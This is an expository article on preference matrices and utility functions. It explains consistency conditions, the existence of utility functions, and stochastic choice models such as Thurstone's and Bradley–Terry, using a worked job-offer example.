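# Utility functions and preference matrices: why a single score per option keeps comparisons consistent, and how separately made comparisons go wrong

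## Preferences written as a table of pairwise comparisons

A preference matrix is a table with one row and one column for each option. The entry for a pair of options shows which of the two a person or group prefers, how strongly, or how often. A utility function gives each option a single number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Anyone who has a utility function can compute a preference matrix from it, but some matrices contain contradictions that no utility function can reproduce. Decision theorists disagree about whether a person or group with such preferences is making a mistake.

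The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, either an individual or a group, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another instead of calling either good. The things compared, here called options, usually exclude one another. If a person says only that she prefers having a dog to having a cat, we don't know how she ranks having both, so "a dog and no cat" is a better-defined option than "a dog".

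Before the twentieth century, most economists treated utility as a quantity of pleasure, and preferring X to Y meant getting more pleasure from X. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should use only comparisons. His view largely prevailed. Economists now usually start with the comparisons and construct a utility function to fit them, so "utility" no longer implies anything about pleasure.

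### Three kinds of entry

By convention, the entry (A, B) is in row A and column B and describes A relative to B. Its content depends on what the researcher asked or observed.

The simplest entry in such a table records a win or a loss. Ramík and Vlach, in *Measuring Consistency and Inconsistency of Pair Comparison Systems*, write 1 if the row option beats the column option, 0 if it loses, and 0.5 if they are equal. League match results have this form, as do answers to the survey question "Which of these two would you rather have?"

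A margin carries more information. It is a positive or negative number for the strength of the preference. *Rating alternatives from pairwise comparisons by solving tropical optimization problems* (2015) interprets it as the number of score units by which the preference for the row option exceeds that for the column option. Margins are harder to collect. Ramík and Vlach describe asking people either to estimate the size of each difference directly or to say whether they prefer A to B by more than they prefer C to D.

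The remaining kind of entry is the probability that the agent picks the row option when offered both. If someone chooses coffee over tea on seven mornings out of ten, the entry in the coffee row and tea column is 0.7. The same number can also mean that seven people in a group of ten always prefer coffee. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* allows a third interpretation, in which the entry is the share of one "unit preference" that goes to the row option. A table of decimals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its compiler arrived at them.

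Some researchers use ratios instead ("A is three times as good as B"), most prominently in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, Thomas Saaty's decision method, which uses a scale from 1/9 to 9. Ratios need no separate treatment, because taking logarithms turns them into margins: a ratio of 3 becomes a margin of about 1.1. *A general unified framework for interval pairwise comparison matrices* (Cavallo and Brunelli, 2017) shows how to convert between ratios, margins and probability-like entries. One of its formulas turns a margin *x* into *eˣ*/(1 + *eˣ*), which always lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the margin is zero. The section on noisy choices discusses whether real agents choose with anything like those probabilities. Margins can also be converted to wins and losses by keeping only the sign, but the original margins cannot then be recovered.

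### The mirror condition

Every pair of options appears in the table twice, once as (A, B) and once as (B, A), and the two entries must be consistent. Margins sum to 0, probabilities and win-or-loss entries sum to 1, and ratios multiply to 1. On the diagonal, where each option is compared with itself, the entry is 0 for margins and conventionally 0.5 for probabilities and win-or-loss entries.

This condition must hold before there is any point in checking chains of preferences, such as whether the agent's view of A and B fits with her view of C. Ramík and Vlach give what they call a drastic example, in which the entries for (A, B) and (B, A) are both 1. The agent then absolutely prefers A to B and also absolutely prefers B to A, which is a contradiction even with only two options.

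Real tables do not always meet the condition. For example, an interviewer might compare A with B on Monday and record a margin of 1, then compare B with A on Friday and record −0.6. One simple repair is to average the two reports of A's advantage, which gives 0.8 in one cell and −0.8 in the other. Everything below assumes that the table already meets the condition, after repairs if necessary.

The mirror condition makes much of the table redundant. A table for *n* options has *n*² cells. Of these, *n* lie on the diagonal, and half of the rest repeat the other half with the sign changed. That leaves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries to fill in, or six for four options.

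### Four job offers

Suppose a person has four job offers, A, B, C and D, and her utilities for them are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the column offer's utility from the row offer's gives the table of margins:

| Margin of row over column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **C** | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **D** | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

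Keeping only the signs gives the win-or-loss version:

| Row against column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The six entries above the diagonal hold all the information in each table. In the win-or-loss version they are all 1, because the offers happen to be listed from best to worst. That version no longer shows that A beats D by four times as much as C does.

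Most terms for preferences describe patterns in tables like these. An agent strictly prefers A to B if she regards A as better, and is indifferent between them if she regards them as exactly equally good, which gives a margin of 0. The phrase "at least as good as" covers both cases.

Her preferences are complete if, for every pair, she either prefers one option or is indifferent, so that no cell in the table is blank. A blank differs from a 0, because having no view about B and C is not the same as judging them equal. (Sometimes neither option seems better, and a small improvement to one still doesn't make it seem better than the other; the section on missing comparisons deals with these cases.) Completeness is a standard assumption in economics, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often manage without it. If the person with four offers knows that she wants A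 more than any of the others, three entries are enough for her to choose, and she can leave the other three blank.

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. When preferences are complete, any failure of transitivity produces a similar loop. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, but A is not at least as good as C, then completeness implies that the agent strictly prefers C to A. The agent may be indifferent in the other two comparisons, but because the preference for C over A is strict, no ranking from best to worst can fit all three.

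### What the numbers in a utility function mean

If utility is ordinal, only the order of the utilities 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 matters. Replacing them with 100, 99, 5 and 1, or with 3, 2, 1 and 0, would leave the win-or-loss table unchanged. Any change that keeps the numbers in order gives an equally good ordinal utility function. Ramík and Vlach recall the standard result that, in effect, complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options are enough for such a function to exist. In the example, counting how many other offers each offer beats gives one, with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0.

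If utility is cardinal, the sizes of the differences also have meaning. The gap between A and B (1) is twice the gap between B and C (0.5), much as one day can warm up by twice as many degrees as another. The usual way to give such statements meaning uses gambles, and goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss between A and D therefore has a utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as B, so the agent should be indifferent between taking B and tossing the coin. If her utilities had been 3, 2, 1 and 0, the toss would have had a utility of 1.5, compared with 2 for B, and she would have taken B. Both sets of utilities rank the four offers in the same order, but they lead to different preferences about the gamble.

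Multiplying all of an agent's cardinal utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which gambles the agent prefers. But doubling the utilities would double every entry in a table of margins with a fixed unit. The table stays the same only when the same number is added to each utility. For example, utilities of 12, 11, 10.5 and 10 produce the margins shown above.

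### Four numbers or six judgements

The person can arrive at the table of margins in two ways. She can store four utilities and subtract one from another whenever a comparison comes up, or she can judge each pair of offers on whatever seems to matter between those two jobs and store six separate judgements. Both procedures can produce the same table, and when they do, you can't tell from it which one she used, but they differ in which other tables they could have produced.

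Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, count how many numbers can vary freely in each case. Separate judgements of *n* options give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 free numbers. Stored utilities give only *n* − 1, since adding a constant to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. For four offers that is six free numbers against three, and for twenty offers it is 190 against 19. Singh and Davidov also show that any table of margins splits in exactly one way into a part made of differences between scores and a cyclic part, orthogonal to the first, that no scores can generate. If a person stores utilities and subtracts them to get the margins, the cyclic part is always zero.

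Suppose the person fills in the table with separate judgements and thinks mostly about the commute when comparing A and D. She writes −1 in the cell where the table above has 2, and 1 in the mirror cell. The table is still complete and well formed, but she now prefers A to B, B to D, and D to A. No assignment of utilities to the four options can produce these preferences, as the next section proves.

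A milder discrepancy is easier to miss. Suppose she leaves the entry for A against D alone and instead changes A against C from 1.5 to 3. Her ranking is still A, B, C, D, with no cycle, and an ordinal utility function still fits it. Yet she prefers A to B by 1 and B to C by 0.5, so any scores that match those margins must put A 1.5 above C, not 3. Singh and Davidov make the same point more generally, showing that a table with a cyclic part can still be transitive if the part made of score differences is large enough to outweigh it. Storing utilities therefore excludes both cycles and margins that do not add up, even when the ranking is sensible.

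Utilities are also easier to update than separate judgements. If the person learns that job B pays slightly better than she thought and raises its utility from 1 to 1.2, the margin of A over B falls to 0.8, that of B over C rises to 0.7, and that of B over D rises to 1.2. With six stored judgements, she has to revise those three herself, and forgetting one makes the table inconsistent. Adding a fifth offer requires one new utility or four new judgements. However, separate judgements let her record something that matters only between two particular jobs, which a single number per job cannot represent.

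Whether she should want that room is in dispute. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues against it with an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro: someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. *There are no coherence theorems* replies to a stronger claim, that theorems show any agent who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility to be liable to follow dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. The essay argues that no such theorems exist. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) observe that many real comparisons, especially in games that involve several skills or strategies, do not follow any single ranking, and that models which assume one can predict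 poorly as a result. Their examples concern who beats whom, not what anyone prefers, so they leave open whether a reasonable agent would ever have preferences that follow no single ranking.

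## Why one utility function always gives a consistent table

The person with four job offers prefers A to B and B to D, but prefers D to A when she lets the commute decide between them. No utility function can produce these preferences. It would need *u*(A) to be greater than *u*(B) and *u*(B) to be greater than *u*(D). Then *u*(A) would be greater than *u*(D), and she would prefer A to D.

### Wins and losses

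The same argument works for any number of options of any kind. For any three numbers, if *x* ≥ *y* and *y* ≥ *z*, then *x* ≥ *z*, so preferences based on a utility function are always transitive. They are also complete, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

The same logic applies to ties. If A and B have equal utilities and B beats C, then A beats C too. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, she must also be indifferent between A and C, and the same holds for any longer chain of ties.

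Conversely, complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options always have a utility function. For the four job offers, counting wins produced one.

In general, let each option's list contain every option it is at least as good as, including itself, and let its utility be the length of that list. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as everything on Y's list, so X's utility is at least as high as Y's. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, X's utility is higher, because X is on its own list but not on Y's. If the agent is indifferent, each utility is at least as high as the other, so they are equal. Completeness rules out any other case.

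Bouyssou and Vincke (2007), in *Binary relations and preference modelling*, write 1 wherever the row option is at least as good as the column option, so a tie puts a 1 in both cells. With this convention, the utility is just the row total. In one of their examples, relabelled here, V and W tie for best, X and Y tie below them, and Z comes last:

| Row at least as good as column | V | W | X | Y | Z | Row total |
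|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **W** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **X** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Y** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Z** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the options are listed from best to worst like this, a staircase-shaped boundary separates the 1s from the 0s. No such ordering exists if an agent's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every row total is then 2, so the three options wrongly appear tied.

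### Infinitely many options

Counting no longer works when an option is better than infinitely many others. Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, replace the count with a sum of weights. They number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on in any order, and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An option's utility is the total weight of the options it is at least as good as. The weights sum to 1, so every total is finite, and a better option always has a higher total than a worse one. The method works for any countable set of options, meaning one whose members can all be put on a numbered list.

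A utility function may not exist when the set of options is uncountable, as the set of real numbers is. Bouyssou and Vincke give a well-known counterexample, adapted here to money and a mug. Each option is an amount of money, which can be any real number of dollars, with or without a mug. The agent always prefers more money, however small the difference, and cares about the mug only when the amounts are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words in a similar way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

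These preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. If one did, then for every amount *x*, the utility of *x* with a mug would be higher than the utility of *x* without one, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different amounts could not overlap, since a larger amount without a mug still beats a smaller amount with one. Every gap contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so each amount of money would have a different rational number. This is impossible, because the rational numbers are countable and the amounts of money are not.

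If money came only in whole cents, the agent could score each option by doubling the number of cents and adding 1 if it includes a mug.

Voorneveld and Weibull cite the exact condition, due to Jean-Yves Jaffray. Complete and transitive preferences have a utility function if and only if some countable set of options meets the following requirement. Whenever the agent prefers *x* to *y*, the set contains two options *d* and *d′* such that *x* is at least as good as *d*, *d* is better than *d′*, and *d′* is at least as good as *y*. In the mug example, no option lies between $5 with a mug and $5 without one, so the set would have to contain both. The same is true of every other amount, so the set would be uncountable.

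The economist Gerard Debreu showed in the 1950s that a more intuitive condition, continuity, is enough for ordinary bundles of goods. If every option in a sequence is at least as good as *y*, and the sequence approaches *x*, continuity requires *x* to be at least as good as *y*. The same must hold for "at least as bad". The agent with the mug breaks this condition. She prefers $5.10, $5.01, $5.001 and so on without a mug to $5 with one, but the sequence approaches $5 without a mug, which she likes less than $5 with one.

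When preferences over bundles are continuous, the bundles with rational quantities can serve as the countable set that Jaffray's condition needs. A continuous utility function then represents the preferences, so its value doesn't jump when quantities change slightly.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to exist. Someone who prefers more money to less, except that she superstitiously ranks exactly $100 below every other amount, has discontinuous preferences. A utility function can still represent them. It assigns −1 to $100 and assigns every other amount from zero up its number of dollars.

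This matters when an economist assumes a utility function over every possible quantity of a good, but not for a table that someone fills in, because that table has finitely many rows.

### Margins

A utility function places a stronger restriction on margins than on wins and losses. Write *d*(A, B) for the margin of A over B, so that *d*(A, B) = *u*(A) − *u*(B). Then

*d*(A, B) + *d*(B, C) = *u*(A) − *u*(B) + *u*(B) − *u*(C) = *u*(A) − *u*(C) = *d*(A, C).

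The margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C, which is called the triangle identity. In the original table of job offers, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 0.5, and A beats C by 1.5. Researchers call a table of margins consistent when the identity holds for every three options.

Longer chains cancel in the same way, so the margins around any closed loop sum to zero. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) explain in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that someone who follows a loop of comparisons must gain as much score as she loses, because she finishes on the option where she started. In the job table, the loop from A to B to C to D and back to A gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 0. With the commute-based entry for A and D, the loop from A to B to D and back to A gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 instead of zero.

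Conversely, a table that satisfies the identity for every three options must come from some set of utilities. To find them, choose any option as a reference, call it option 1, and set *u*(*i*) = *d*(*i*, 1) for every option *i*. Then

*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*) = *d*(*i*, 1) − *d*(*j*, 1) = *d*(*i*, 1) + *d*(1, *j*) = *d*(*i*, *j*).

The second step uses the mirror condition and the last uses the triangle identity. Every entry in the table comes back.

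Each column of the table lists the utilities, possibly shifted by a constant. Column D of the job table is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, the utilities that produced the table. Column A is 0, −1, −1.5 and −2, the same utilities minus 2. Barbieri, Boccuto and Vitale (2021), in *Algebraic structures for pairwise comparison matrices*, prove that any column of a consistent table can serve as the utilities, and so can the average of all the columns, which for the job offers is 1.125, 0.125, −0.375 and −0.875.

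Two sets of utilities for the same table can differ only by an added constant. If *u* and *v* both fit the table, then *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*) = *v*(*i*) − *v*(*j*) for every pair, so *u*(*i*) − *v*(*i*) is the same number for every option.

This converse requires an entry for every pair. Suppose the person compares her job offers only in a ring, and prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, each by 1. No three offers have all their comparisons filled in, so she cannot violate the triangle identity. But the margins around the ring sum to 4 rather than 0, so no utilities fit. Jiang and colleagues give a larger example with six options, in which every complete triangle satisfies the identity but a loop through all six does not. When comparisons are missing, a consistency check must therefore include the longer loops too.

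### The matrix form

Linear algebra expresses the same facts more compactly. Let *u* be the column of utilities, *e* a column of ones, and ᵀ the operation that turns a column into a row. The table of margins is then

*M* = *u eᵀ* − *e uᵀ*.

The first term repeats each option's utility along its row, so row A of the job table starts as 2, 2, 2, 2. The second term subtracts the list 2, 1, 0.5, 0 from every row, which turns row A into 0, 1, 1.5, 2. The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal.

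Each row is a single number repeated across the columns, minus the same list of utilities, so any two rows differ by the same amount in every column. For example, row A minus row B is 1, 1, 1, 1. A full table can therefore be checked quickly by subtracting one row from another. If the result varies from column to column, the table is inconsistent.

The matrix also has rank 2 unless all the utilities are equal, in which case it contains only zeros. The rank is the number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. In the job table, rows A and D are enough. For example, row B is their average.

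However, a rank of 2 does not prove consistency. *Rank Aggregation via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2011) uses the rank-2 form to model rankings, but notes that skew-symmetric matrices have other rank-2 factorizations. Skew-symmetric matrices always have even rank, so every nonzero table of margins for three options has rank 2, including the pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 1.

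Larger tables can have the same problem. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, study games in which each player *i* has two numbers, *u*(*i*) and *v*(*i*), and the margin of *i* over *j* is *u*(*i*)*v*(*j*) − *v*(*i*)*u*(*j*). If *v* is 1 for everyone, the margin is an ordinary difference of scores. But if the pairs (*u*(*i*), *v*(*i*)) are evenly spaced points on a circle centered at the origin, the players form one long cycle, and the matrix of margins still has rank 2.

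### Ratios

For tables of ratios, multiplication replaces addition. If *a*(*i*, *j*) says how many times as good *i* is as *j*, the triangle identity becomes

*a*(*i*, *k*) = *a*(*i*, *j*) · *a*(*j*, *k*).

*Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli and Fedrizzi, 2013) explains consistency as requiring every indirect comparison to confirm the direct one. A table of ratios is consistent if and only if there are positive weights such that *a*(*i*, *j*) = *w*(*i*)/*w*(*j*). The logarithms of these weights are the utilities. For ratios, rank is a complete test, because the table is consistent exactly when all its columns are proportional, which means it has rank 1.

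A price list is, in effect, a utility function for a table of exchange rates. Suppose traders swap one apple for two pears and one pear for three plums. An apple should then be worth six plums. If someone sells apples for five plums, a trader can buy one, swap it for two pears, swap those for six plums, and gain a plum. Jiang and colleagues point out that, if every pair of goods can be exchanged, a single set of prices fits all the rates exactly when no cycle of three trades yields a profit like this.

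The multiplication rule can also require an answer that the scale doesn't allow. Saaty's scale stops at 9, so a person who calls A five times as good as B and B three times as good as C cannot enter the 15 that consistency requires for A over C.

### How many entries are free

As shown in the previous section, the table has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, and the utilities have *n* − 1 free numbers. The difference, (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2, is the number of independent constraints on the margins.

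| Options | Entries above the diagonal | Free numbers in the utilities | Independent constraints | Sets of three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 171 | 1,140 |

There are fewer independent constraints than sets of three options, because some triangle identities follow from others. The proof of the converse used only triangles that contain option 1, so checking those is enough. With four job offers, if the identity holds for A, B and C, for A, B and D, and for A, C and D, it also holds for B, C and D. Singh and Davidov prove the corresponding fact about cycles, that any cycle among three options is a combination of three other three-option cycles that all pass through a fourth option.

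For margins, each of these constraints is an exact equation. A person who set 45 margins independently would have to satisfy 36 equations by luck. (A later section discusses how rarely independently set wins and losses turn out to be transitive.)

If a table is known to be consistent, most of the comparisons are unnecessary. Koczkodaj and Szybowski (2013) prove in *Pairwise Comparisons Simplified* that, for *n* options, *n* − 1 comparisons determine the whole table if they connect all the options without forming a loop, and that fewer are never enough. With four options, there are 20 ways to choose three of the six comparisons. Sixteen of these determine the table, and the other four fail because they compare three options with one another and leave out the fourth.

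*On Orthogonal Projections on the Space of Consistent Pairwise Comparisons Matrices* (2020) concludes that inconsistency comes from "superfluous input data". This is true in that someone who makes only *n* − 1 connected comparisons cannot contradict herself, but extra comparisons can also reveal mistakes. Koczkodaj and Szybowski consider a chain of seven options in which each of the six ratios is 20% too high. These errors multiply to 1.2⁶, or almost 3, so the ratio between the two ends of the chain is nearly 200% too high. The completed table is still consistent. A direct comparison of the two end options would probably have exposed the error.

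### Transitive preferences whose margins do not add up

The previous section gave an example of margins that do not add up even though the ranking is sensible. Singh and Davidov construct a family of examples to show how large this mismatch can get before a cycle appears. They start with margins that add up, in which A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. They then add a multiple of the pure cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 1. The table below shows the results as that multiple increases.

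| Amount of cycle added | A over B | B over C | A over C | A over C if the identity held | Resulting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | A, then B, then C |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | A, then B, then C |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | A over B, B over C, A and C tied |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 8 | A over B, B over C, C over A |

In the second row, the margin of A over C is far below the 4 that the other two entries require, but the ranking stays the same. Transitivity fails only when the amount added reaches 2. *On strict ranking by pairwise comparisons* (2025) similarly shows that a table of ratios can determine a strict ranking without being consistent, as long as the pattern of entries above and below 1 fits that ranking.

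Bertrand and colleagues show that fitting scores to such a table can produce the wrong ranking. Their example uses Elo, the rating system best known from chess, which gives each player one score and predicts results from the difference between scores. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability 0.55 each, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.95. The players clearly rank 1, 2, 3. But the Elo fit they examine sets the scores so that each player's predicted win probabilities add up to the same total as the actual ones. That total is 1.1 for player 1 and 1.4 for player 2, so the fit gives player 2 the higher score and wrongly predicts that player 2 will usually beat player 1.

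Bertrand and colleagues found that, on data from real games including chess and StarCraft II, a method that allows two numbers per player predicted results better than Elo. This finding is about who wins games, so it isn't evidence of how often people's preferences have this form. It does show that a clear ranking is not enough to justify a single cardinal score.

### Consistent and wrong

Using one utility function guarantees that the table's entries are consistent with one another, but not that any of them is right. Koczkodaj and Szybowski observe that even random positive numbers produce a consistent table if each entry is the ratio of two of them.

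Suppose the person with four job offers misreads the salary for job D and gives the job a utility of 0 instead of 3. She now ranks D last instead of first, and all three comparisons involving D are wrong. Every triangle identity still holds, so no consistency check can find the mistake. If she had judged each pair separately and made a slip in a single entry, two of the four triangles would have failed, and she could have traced the error to the pair they share.

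Brunelli and Fedrizzi describe a common assumption in decision analysis, that people whose comparisons are more consistent are more likely to be experts who are paying attention. This is plausible when someone has judged each pair separately, because a careless person would be unlikely to satisfy dozens of equations by chance. But it is a poor inference when someone has scored the options and subtracted the scores, because the table would be consistent even if they knew nothing about the options.

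The same caution applies when a researcher fits a utility function to someone else's comparisons. Averaging the columns, for example, produces a utility for every option in any complete table. For the pure cycle among A, B and C, it gives all three a utility of 0. The table computed from these utilities is consistent only because every table computed from a utility function is. It shows the agent as indifferent among the three options, when the agent has a strict preference between each pair.

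Bouyssou and Vincke find it "striking" how often analysts have maximized a utility function without much investigation of whether it was an adequate model of the preferences. To check this, analysts would have to compare the fitted table with the original answers, which they can do only if they collected more than the *n* − 1 comparisons needed to fit a utility function to *n* options.

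## Choices with noise: probabilities derived from one utility function

Davidson and Marschak (1958) point out in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that people faced with the same options do not always make the same choice, even when the circumstances seem the same in every relevant respect. The person with four job offers might pick B over C on Monday and C over B on Friday. Her answers contradict each other, but she may still have a utility function and misjudge the utilities slightly, by a different amount each time.

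### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a model on this idea in his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which describes people comparing samples of handwriting. The same sample looks better on some occasions than on others, and an observer picks whichever of two samples looks better at the time.

For the job offers, suppose that in each comparison the person perceives offer *i* as having utility *u*(*i*) + *e*(*i*). The error *e*(*i*) follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently of the other errors. She chooses *i* over *j* when *u*(*i*) + *e*(*i*) is the larger number, which happens when *e*(*j*) − *e*(*i*) is less than *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*). The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2. Writing *P*(*i*, *j*) for the probability that she picks *i* over *j*,

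*P*(*i*, *j*) = Φ((*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The utilities enter the formula only through the margin.

Thurstone used the formula in reverse, to infer utilities from proportions. If she picks A over B 76% of the time, the formula gives a margin of one σ, because Φ(1/√2) is 0.76.

This is the simplest of five cases in Thurstone's paper. The general law allows some options to be harder to judge than others, and the errors for two options to be correlated. A reader in a generous mood may overrate both samples of handwriting, or an unusually fine sample may make the one beside it look worse. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves that if all the errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the correlation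 rescales the utilities but doesn't change the predictions. For example, a mood that raises every option equally cancels out when the person compares them.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Luce's rule

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses odds. If someone picks *i* over *j* with probability 0.75, the odds are 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1. The model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to the margin:

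ln(*P*(*i*, *j*) / *P*(*j*, *i*)) = *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*).

When the margin is *x*, solving for the probability gives *eˣ*/(1 + *eˣ*), the conversion formula from the first section. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the job offers alongside those from Thurstone's model, with σ set to 1.2 so that the two models nearly match.

| Margin | Pairs of offers | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, σ = 1.2 |
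|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B over C, C over D | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| 1 | A over B, B over D | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 1.5 | A over C | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| 2 | A over D | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an assumption about larger menus. Luce's Choice Axiom implies that the odds of picking one option rather than another do not depend on what else is available. As Yellott recounts, Luce proved that the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive number *v* and the agent picks it with probability *v* divided by the sum of the *v*s on the menu. With two options and *v* = *eᵘ*, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the person chooses from all four offers at once, she picks A 58% of the time, B 21%, C 13% and D 8%. A is about 2.7 times as likely as B, the same as when those two are the only offers.

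Luce's rule also follows from perceived utilities with errors, if the errors have a double exponential distribution instead of a normal one. Yellott's proof can be pictured as a race between alarms, one for each option. Each alarm rings after a random wait, at an average rate that stays constant over time and equals the option's *v*. The option whose alarm rings first wins, and each option's chance of winning is its *v* divided by the total. The negative logarithm of each waiting time is *u* plus a double exponential error, so the first alarm to ring belongs to the option with the highest perceived utility.

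Luce's rule is less plausible when options are near-duplicates. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose coffee or tea, and a waiter adds a second, identical cup of coffee. The rule predicts that she will take coffee two times out of three, although she has no new reason to want it. This objection concerns menus of three or more options, but similar options also cause problems in pairwise comparisons, as discussed below.

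Yellott mentions a large set of pairwise choice data from real agents, published by Richard Dawkins in 1969, that the Bradley–Terry model, Thurstone's model and Dawkins's own threshold model all fit very well. This supports the general picture of a single scale with noise, but it doesn't show which kind of noise is right, because the three models make nearly identical predictions.

### Predicting a pair that nobody has compared

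Since margins satisfy the triangle identity, log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model do too. Suppose a researcher knows only that the person picks A over B with probability 0.731 and B over C with probability 0.622. The log-odds are 1 and 0.5, so the log-odds of A over C must be their sum, 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.818. Equivalently, the odds multiply to about 4.48 (2.72 × 1.65), and 4.48/5.48 is 0.818.

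Thurstone's model makes the same kind of prediction but adds values of Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, instead of log-odds. From the same two probabilities, it predicts 0.823 and Dawkins's model predicts 0.797. Even if the researcher knew the other two probabilities exactly, she would need nearly 20,000 answers about A and C for the gap between 0.818 and 0.823 to reach two standard errors. A much lower observed proportion, such as 0.6, would be evidence against all three models after far fewer answers.

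The noise also gives utility a unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, a utility margin of 1 always means odds of 2.72 to 1. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the probability of choosing A over B is 0.731. Doubling every utility raises that probability to 0.881, so someone who observes the probabilities can tell the two sets of utilities apart.

However, this unit measures how reliably someone chooses, which may differ from how much she cares. Almost everyone would take $101 over $100 every time. The Bradley–Terry model never gives a probability of exactly 1, so it can approximate this only with a very large margin in utility, even though the extra dollar matters little.

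### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity is about fixed preferences, so researchers use related conditions for probabilities. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives the three standard ones. Suppose the agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Then

- weak stochastic transitivity requires *P*(A, C) to be at least 0.5;
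- moderate stochastic transitivity requires *P*(A, C) to be at least the smaller of *P*(A, B) and *P*(B, C);
- strong stochastic transitivity requires *P*(A, C) to be at least the larger of the two.

An agent meets a condition if it holds for every three options, in every order. The examples below show how the conditions differ.

| *P*(A, B) | *P*(B, C) | *P*(A, C) | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
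| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Weak |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Weak and moderate |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | All three |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.857 | All three, and the Bradley–Terry model |

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that the weak condition is transitivity if "at least as good as" means "chosen at least half the time". In the second row, the ranking A, B, C still predicts the more frequent choice in every pair. But if differences in utility determined the probabilities, the agent would choose A over C more often than A over B, because A's utility would be further above C's than above B's. She actually chooses A over C less often than A over B.

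Probabilities can meet the strong condition without fitting the Bradley–Terry model. In the fourth row, the odds are 1.5 for A over B and 4 for B over C, so the model requires odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6 for A over C, or a probability of 0.857. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) arranges the models as nested sets, with Bradley–Terry and Thurstone inside the strong condition, strong inside moderate, and moderate inside weak.

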